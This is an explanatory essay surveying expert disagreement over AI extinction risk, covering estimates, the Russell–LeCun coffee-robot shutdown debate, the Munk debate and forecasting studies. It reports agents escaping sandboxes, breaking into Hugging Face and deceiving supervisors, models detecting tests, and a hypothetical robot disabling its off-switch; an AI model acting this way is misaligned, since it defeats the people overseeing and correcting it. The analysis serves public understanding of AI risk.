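On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

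Coxon wrote that his colleagues sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to him, many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

Several of those colleagues backed him within two days. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

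Others gave numbers, though for different events and periods. The table also includes two later or earlier forecasts by researchers about the technology itself.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction, no period given | 10% is reasonable |
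| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano, September | The same within three years | 15% |
| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within one year, if nothing slows AI down | 1 in 3 |
| Jeff Clune, July | A self-improving AI exists within two years | About 10% |
| Jeff Clune, July | The same within five years | 50% |

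None of the first four rows contains a claim that catastrophe is likely. "Could kill us all" is true whether the probability is 4% or 90%, so many people who heard Coxon's warning probably imagined a higher number than his colleagues had in mind. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline was about four years away.

Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but also saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He may have reached the lower number by adjusting for colleagues who disagree with him. If so, experts' estimates are less independent than they appear in a list.

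### Christiano's reasons

Christiano gave the most carefully explained warning. On September 9, 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He once led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

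His argument uses all three of the basic ones:

1. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. The resulting feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. Six months of it could then bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer.
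3. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done.
4. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and raise the cost of failure, so people would probably lose control of the resulting superintelligence for good.

Christiano called the evidence for the second step very uncertain, which fits the published estimates of *r*. He also described his percentages as a way to convey his beliefs, not the output of a model. They still imply that the risk rises after the first year, since a risk of 4% in the first year and 15% over three years means an average of about 6% in each of the second and third years.

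He gave the one-in-three estimate in a November interview, which *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes. It is much higher than 4% because it is the chance that such a system will exist, not the chance that people will lose control of it. If the two estimates describe roughly the same year, and every catastrophe he has in mind requires such a system, they imply about a 12% chance (4 ÷ 33) of losing control of the system if it exists. The true figure could be higher, since he assumed that nobody slows down when he gave the one-in-three estimate, but not when he gave the 4%.

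Christiano has worked on these risks for many years, and in 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His statement therefore shows that a specialist who already accepted the basic arguments now expected them to matter within months or years, not that a skeptic had changed his mind.

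AI company leaders also called for caution. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### LeCun's position

In an interview published on October 1, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to followers of effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded". He also thought executives who say AI could kill everyone were frightening the public and running the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

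The remarks the press covered most are about people's motives and state of mind. His technical reasons, which he has mostly given elsewhere, are more interesting.

Yann LeCun thinks large language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, which works well when sequences are fairly predictable. In a talk in Seoul, reported in Chinese by IT之家 (*AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026), he said that code and mathematics are predictable in this way but most information about the physical world is not. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

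LeCun expects human-level AI eventually. He told MIT Technology Review that it would not arrive within the next two years, because huge conceptual advances were missing. He thinks AI needs "world models", which would learn how the world works and predict the consequences of an action in advance.

*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean press report on Yann LeCun's visit to Seoul, quotes him as saying that AI advances gradually in many areas at once, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also thought current AI was not smart enough to control people.

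Finally, he thinks engineers can make advanced AI safe. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning. He denies the alignment argument most directly here, and he had already disputed it with Russell in 2019.

LeCun denies different premises of the argument for AI risk when he discusses current and future systems. He thinks today's systems lack the ability to take over, and he expects designers to be able to control the objectives of future systems that have it. He sees no dangerous moment in the transition because he expects progress to be gradual.

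In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception complicates his first claim, because those skills matter most for automating AI research. A system that can't drive a car might still find better ways to train its successor, and that successor might not share its weaknesses. LeCun would presumably reply that improving a language model only produces a better language model, without supplying the missing concepts. No published evidence settles this, though the agents in this year's shadow evaluations showed poor research judgment, which gives him some support.

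The claim about safe design is harder to assess because nobody has yet built the systems he describes. His preference for safety by design also implies some doubt about fine-tuning, which companies now use on the models they release. In Seoul, however, he said developers could fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. Both sides of the AI risk debate have since treated it as support for what they already believed.

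LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to hold the agents. He considered such incidents totally preventable and said many AI companies don't understand basic cybersecurity.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He said OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" that encouraged AI agents to do whatever they wanted.

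Hinton drew a different lesson from the same facts. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that the agents were given a narrow task, to exploit a software flaw, and worked out for themselves how to cooperate and deceive their human supervisors. He sees this as an example of subgoals, his name for the intermediate goals in instrumental convergence. An AI pursuing a larger goal might take control away from people simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

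Geoffrey Hinton gave the example of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. Skeptics of AI risk often make the second point. Hinton replies that a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and that current systems mainly care about completing the task.

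These readings conflict less than they seem to. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, and the result was a break-in that OpenAI did not want, then LeCun has described a small example of the problem that the alignment argument warns about. OpenAI may be to blame for inadequate safeguards, but the incident is also evidence of how such agents behave. The main disagreement is over whether better safeguards will be enough as the systems get more capable.

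In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the proof checker Lean agreed that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks. But the researcher argued that even somebody who knew about every mistake in advance would not have predicted how the agents would misbehave. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group, which their individual rewards would not obviously encourage.

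The researcher reduced the case for risk to two premises. The first, which is the alignment argument with supporting evidence, is that models develop goals nobody intended and often do extreme things to achieve them. The second, which is close to instrumental convergence, is that being able to overpower humanity would give models many new ways to achieve those goals.

The researcher also claims that models can increasingly detect when people are testing them, so we may learn almost nothing from good behavior in future tests about what they would do if nobody could stop them. This could well be true, but it makes the first premise very hard to disprove. If bad behavior confirms the worry and good behavior doesn't count against it, a skeptic could fairly ask what evidence would change the researcher's mind.

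Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the first attack. This shows that containment was harder for OpenAI than LeCun implied when he called the incidents preventable, although he could reply that the same company designed both the original defenses and the added ones.

Fortune (2023) quotes LeCun's confidence that people are "not stupid enough" to give enormous power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. OpenAI did use sandboxes, and their failure also counts against this reassurance. The agents had far less than the "infinite power" he was talking about, but his reassurance depended on developers being competent, and by 2026 he was saying that many were not.

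### What other skeptics deny

Skeptics often use the same phrase, "science fiction", for quite different objections.

Andrew Ng called warnings of human extinction from AI science fiction in September 2026. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called them a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, and that he had said the same to a US Senate forum in 2023. When he earlier compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was objecting that the concern was premature. His newer objection is about the motives behind the warnings, and it doesn't contradict any of the basic arguments for AI risk, because a company can exploit a real danger.

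Jordan denies that AI will become vastly more capable than people. He describes Hinton as reasoning that scientists have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, can copy it as often as they like, and can combine what the copies learn to produce superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But Hinton's argument in 2023 relied on digital systems learning differently from brains, so the first step doesn't really describe his view. And sharing knowledge among copies is an ordinary technique in training large models. Jordan's stronger objection is his doubt that copying and sharing would lead to superintelligence.

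Jerry Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in the field in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to think AI systems would come alive, realize that people were exploiting them and rise up. Russell and Hinton do not claim this, and their arguments don't require an AI to have any feelings about people. Kaplan does worry about nearer-term dangers, including cybersecurity, and considers agents a more serious matter than chatbots.

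In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but accepts that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks. He also defends Coxon against false stories about Coxon's career. He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies think, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

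### Statements about self-improvement

Researchers who work on self-improving AI disagree too. Schlak (2026) spoke to several that summer for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia compared the field with image generation ten years ago, when the pictures were poor but about to improve rapidly. He said solutions existed for every obstacle and only needed refining.

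Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, was more doubtful. He said that AI could not yet run the self-improvement loop by itself, and he was uncertain whether it ever would. According to Yang, people still had to decide which part of the code an AI should improve, because current models could not break a goal like "develop a superintelligence" into useful tasks. He said the models were also bad at judging their own results, and the loop may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether its latest change was good.

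Jürgen Schmidhuber expected the loop to succeed, as he had when Kruel emailed him more than a decade earlier. But he now expected the real leap to come later, when robots can operate machines and tools well enough to build more robots. That would be much slower than an explosion in software, since factories take years to build.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that existing systems can improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own programming tools and tests the changes. But he denies that this is close to a self-sustaining process, and compares it with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years they still can't get those components to sustain one another.

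The comparison to a cell is useful because it shows that parts can succeed separately and still be far from a working whole. But a cell fails completely if one essential process is missing, whereas people can do whatever an AI research system can't yet do and hand over those tasks one at a time. Klainerman also asks what objective a machine could optimize to invent something like calculus. This is a strong point if AI progress depends on such inventions, but the loop may not need them if steady gains in efficiency are enough.

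Richard Socher runs a company, co-founded with Clune, that is trying to build self-improving AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports that Socher dismissed "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" that people now disguise as research. Socher accepts the premise that Yang and Klainerman doubt, but denies that it leads to disaster.

### How much the statements can show

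These statements show that leading experts disagree. Some researchers who understand the technology well are worried, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, but others, such as LeCun and Jordan, are not. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI researchers "disagree among themselves about the different scenarios", according to the record on openparliament.ca.

Public statements can't show how common either view is. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors in 2023, so a view held by only 1% of them would still have about 200 supporters, enough for an impressive open letter or years of interviews. Zeteo's article names nine people, including Coxon, but it would have been easy to find nine whether one in twenty or most of the staff at these companies agreed with him. Jordan's impression that researchers don't share Coxon's fear is no more reliable, and it fits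 poorly with the median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

Attention further skews which researchers' views the public hears. Klainerman reports that Coxon's thread received more than 170 million views within days. A moderately concerned researcher who puts the risk at about 2% has little reason to say so publicly and would probably reach few people.

#### Commercial interest

Each side accuses the other of having a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Coxon resigned, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Warnings about how powerful a product may become can also advertise it. Jordan adds that talk of saving humanity gives a listed company a ready excuse for missing its targets.

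But LeCun's business depends on his technical opinion. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, and Brown University (2026) reports that it had raised over $1 billion by April. In the same talk, he called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Socher's company needs investors to believe that self-improving AI is achievable and safe. Hinton has no company to promote, though Jordan counts this against him, as a sign that he has never built services for real people.

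As with Field's interviewees, commercial interest is a weaker reason to distrust individual employees. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would gladly give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying so required no sacrifice, but Coxon did leave his job, though Jordan replies that people like Coxon keep their stock options. Forlini notes that some staff at AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counseling or taken time off because of their fears. LeCun sees such distress as a sign of paranoia, but it is hard to explain if the fear is only marketing.

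Lobbying is a more useful test of a company's views than its statements. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted governments to restrain the whole industry would have had good reason to support the proposals.

#### Fear of speaking

Russell said around 2015 that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were privately coming to take AI risk very seriously. Hinton waited until he had left Google before voicing concern publicly. In 2026, Coxon described the same gap between private and public views, though by then many of his colleagues were willing to agree with him under their own names.

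A dispute at OpenAI soon gave employees a new reason to be cautious. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on October 9 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

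OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The three employees wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Someone at OpenAI who shares their worries could now reasonably decide to keep quiet, even if the company's account is accurate.

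Public statements may understate concern among lab employees. They may also understate skepticism, since a skeptic on a team whose leaders talk about extinction might not want to call those leaders deluded, though LeCun can do so from outside. Nobody has measured either effect. An anonymous survey of lab employees could do so by comparing what they believe with what they have been willing to say in public.

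## Debates between researchers who disagree

When LeCun dismisses a danger in one interview and Hinton describes it in another, neither has to say which step of the other's reasoning is wrong. A few researchers have argued with each other directly, in writing or on a stage, and in one project two opposing groups talked for weeks. These exchanges make it easier to see what the participants disagree about.

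### The coffee-fetching robot

In a 2019 Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. In their view, intelligence doesn't produce that drive, so designers would have to build it in.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell and Bengio joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces their comments. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began with instrumental convergence, using the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

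Russell then put the argument in mathematical form using a simple Markov decision process, a model of an agent that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing is better however small the chance of shutdown is, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

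Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, so people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected problems appeared.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
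5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

None of these replies is an objection to Russell's calculation itself. The first works for a single cup of coffee but not for Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. The fifth was a doubtful generalization, because general-purpose language models have since replaced many specialized programs. LeCun relied most on the second and third. He compared Russell's example to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when carmakers already know this and fit brakes.

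Suppose the designers in this example subtract 0.5 from the robot's reward if it switches off the human. The robot gains only 0.01 by pressing the button, so it leaves the human alone. If its task is worth 1,000 instead of 1, it gains 10 by pressing the button, which is more than the penalty, but the designers can fix that with a larger penalty.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best strategy, since they might retaliate, and added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The force field would protect the robot's reward as well as switching off the human would, but a penalty for switching off the human would not apply to it. Designers would need a second penalty for force fields, and then a third for whatever the robot tried next. Another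 participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

### Where the two sides stopped answering the same question

Russell addressed what a machine with a fixed objective would do, while LeCun addressed whether people would build such a machine and then be unable to correct it. Both could be right, because the robot in Russell's model does press the button, but perhaps nobody will ever build it.

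Russell and LeCun were largely answering different questions when they argued about Facebook. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, had asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell replied that companies do it all the time, for example when they choose social media posts to maximize clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point because Facebook had needed to replace a bad objective, while LeCun thought it supported his own view because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

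LeCun's position also changed during the exchange. His article had presented self-preservation as something designers would have to build in. By the end he accepted that it could arise as a subgoal, but said subgoals were much weaker than built-in drives. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans, which don't live in groups, would try to dominate one another. The example is weak evidence because an animal that lives alone gains little from dominating others, so instrumental convergence wouldn't predict that it would try.

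LeCun eventually said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. This is much narrower than the disagreement they started with. It leaves the shutdown argument as the main issue, because according to that argument, a system would protect its objective from correction.

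Bengio replied that more powerful agents can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives and do more damage, leaving less time to react. He had earlier suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% means human extinction, the expected toll is about eight million deaths. Two people could agree on that probability and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

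Alex Turner, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought the discussion might disorient a newcomer. He said the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objective. Russell had shown that the probability is not zero, but not that it is high for the objectives designers would really choose, and LeCun had offered no estimate either.

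LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out a task and could not depart from it. He compared debating future autonomous systems to "arguing about the sex of angels". His description of AI systems was fair in 2019, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that it no longer holds.

### The Munk Debate

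Bengio and LeCun met again in Toronto on June 22, 2023, this time in front of an audience. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who studies AI, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

Griffiths (2023), who moderated the debate, interviewed all four beforehand. Tegmark described three routes to extinction. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, a person might deliberately use AI to kill as many people as possible, or companies, armies and governments might hand over decisions to AI because they would lose to their competitors if they refused. The third route doesn't require a misaligned objective or resistance to shutdown, so someone could reject all three basic arguments and still worry about it.

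Bengio expected that once many people had access to AI smarter than humans, somebody would give it dangerous instructions, on purpose or by mistake. He also argued from instrumental convergence.

LeCun called AI safety an ordinary engineering problem. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had invented them. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in a sandbox and improve them gradually. He thought they wouldn't build the technology if they couldn't make it safe.

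He also conceded that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if they reached human-level intelligence. This didn't worry him because he thought they never would, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. About a year and a half of that period remains, and the leading systems are still language models. Someone who accepted everything else he said in 2023 but expected language models to keep improving would therefore have had reason to be alarmed.

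Mitchell made the more basic objection that AI systems have no desires or agency and are tools that people use. She complained that the press had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and lied to the worker, when a person had guided it with prompts and typed everything in. She considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, but thought society had enough layers of protection to survive it.

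Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, compares the positions that Bengio, Tegmark, LeCun and Mitchell took on stage. He sides with Bengio and Tegmark and is often harsh about their opponents, but his comparison shows that LeCun and Mitchell reached their shared conclusion from different premises.

| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
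| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, because people will make it docile | No, because AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious users cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, because other people will have better AI | No, because AI won't make existing threats much worse |

Someone could therefore vote against the motion because they thought superhuman AI was far away, or because they thought it was coming and engineers would control it. Evidence that AI was advancing quickly would undermine Mitchell's case but not LeCun's.

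In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes (2023), who also favors the motion, lists several ways the debaters talked past one another. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because people would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would deal with it. In Byrnes's analogy, an outsider can truthfully say that fires rarely spread through cities, but a fire chief has to treat the possibility as extremely serious, because the fire department's work is part of the reason they rarely do.

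The debaters also kept changing the subject to how soon superhuman AI would arrive, though the motion had no deadline. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that this argument assumes the motion is false, since a large chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it drew some away from other problems.

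#### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers asked the audience to cast their second vote by email. Early results showed 61% support, and a reader of von Wendt's post later reported a final figure of 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

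The swing is very weak evidence about the arguments. It is unclear how many people answered the email. If 500 people replied, the margin of error would have been about four points either way, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Almost two thirds of the voters still supported the motion, although it had officially lost.

A correction from Bengio is better evidence about researchers. Von Wendt had reported that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio explained that those figures were estimates of the chance of superhuman AI, not of the danger from it, and that he got them from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop. Most of them had little or no exposure to AI safety.

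### Weeks of discussion between forecasters and specialists

People debating in public have an incentive not to concede. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to remove that incentive with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In a tournament the institute had run in 2022, specialists gave much higher estimates of the risk from AI than generalist forecasters did, and arguing with each other did not close the gap.

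For the follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned participants were specialists. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events on many subjects, who had been among the more skeptical participants in the earlier tournament. Few of the 22 were machine learning researchers, so the project is better evidence of how such disagreements work than of opinion in the field.

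The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, reports that neither the concerned group nor the skeptics moved substantially toward the other. The concerned group spent a median of 31 hours reading, writing and arguing, and the skeptics spent 80, far longer than anyone in Field's five-minute reading experiment. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

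The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, that could be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

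New evidence can widen the gap between two people's estimates even when it raises both. Suppose METR reported such a system, and a skeptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to 1% while a concerned participant's rose from 20% to 25%. The skeptic's estimate would have increased about eightfold, but the gap would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 24.

The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The skeptics thought AI could do serious harm, but they mainly doubted that it would do something so extreme so soon.

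The skeptics had spent two working weeks on the arguments, so these results suggest that hearing the arguments is not enough to persuade skeptics. But the institute had chosen people from both ends of the range of opinion, and people in the middle might be easier to persuade. The team's later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), mentions "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

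### A book talk at Harvard

A much shorter event in March 2026 appeared to change more minds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

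In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 of the roughly 180 people who came to the event answered the same questions before and after it. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest gave the same answer.

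Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity had kept people's estimates low, but before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, which counts against it.

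The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median answer before Soares spoke was in the 40–60% range. Conference authors who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 had a median of 5%. People who come to such a talk may be unusually willing to believe the speaker, and those who disliked it could have left without filling in the second survey. Answering again minutes later also encourages people to give the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject, so the survey can't show how machine learning researchers would react. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who reported on how persuasive the event was.

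### Comparing people who never met

Most researchers who disagree about AI risk never debate each other, but their reasoning can still be compared. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into conclusions and premises. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. The September 2026 version covers episodes up to March 2026.

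For existential risk, the team paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and identified where each pair conflicted. Some conflicts would disappear if the speakers resolved another one first, so the team counted the underlying conflicts separately. On average, 40% of the underlying conflicts were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about current facts, and 11% were about values.

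One comparison sets LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found three underlying disagreements between them:

- whether AI will become capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure and make it recoverable
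- whether the history of people inventing countermeasures to new technology applies to a danger that allows no second attempt

LeCun had taken much the same positions against Russell in 2019, when he argued that people would update objectives as problems appeared and that a second machine could stop a rogue one. The similarity suggests that he and his critics disagree mainly about whether people will be able to correct mistakes.

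The method is limited because nobody in these pairs could clarify a remark or concede a point, and the models had to infer much of what speakers left unsaid, including over 40% of the value premises in the whole collection. A few talkative guests could also appear in hundreds of pairs. But the adversarial collaboration, which gave participants weeks to uncover hidden values, also found that participants disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and what it will do.

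### Who has to prove what

Some disagreements remain even when two people have the same evidence, because each thinks the other has the burden of proof. Byrnes thought Mitchell wanted a mathematical model, tested against data, before she would take extinction seriously. He asked readers to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth. Nobody could calculate the probability that the aliens would wipe people out, but he thought it would be absurd to treat it as negligible.

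The fleet example is a good answer to anyone who demands a formula, but it is less convincing as an analogy because everyone in the example can see the ships. Mitchell denied that anything comparable was visible in 2023, and thought the burden of proof was on people predicting something unprecedented.

One reader of Byrnes's post argued that people worried about AI need to show only, say, a 5% chance of dangerous AI within 20 years, while people who say there is nothing to worry about need to show that the chance is almost zero. Another reader objected that this reasoning could justify precautions against nearly any imaginable disaster. The objection resembles a common complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

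Bengio addressed that complaint in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He went through about a dozen objections, including that superhuman AI is impossible or decades away, that very intelligent machines would be kind, that companies and existing laws will keep AI safe, and that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He replied to the comparison with Pascal's wager by arguing that there are good reasons to think the probability of catastrophe is far from negligible, so the argument for caution doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

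That reply works against someone who accepts a figure like the 5% median among conference authors. It won't persuade someone who shares LeCun's view at the Munk Debate that the risk is about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. A 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, compared with 80 at one in 100 million. Before LeCun and Bengio could usefully argue about who bears the burden of proof, they would have to explain why their starting estimates differ by a factor of five million.

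## Explanations for the disagreement

Several people have tried to explain why colleagues as well informed as Bengio and LeCun disagree so sharply about AI risk. Their explanations concern what researchers have read, what they want to be true, how they reason, and what kind of thing they think AI is. Each explanation implies something different about who will be skeptical and what would change their minds, so the explanations can be checked against the evidence.

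### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Perhaps skeptics simply don't know the case they are rejecting. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describes six kinds of skeptic:

- people with no training in the subject
- experts in the wrong subject, including AI researchers who have never studied safety
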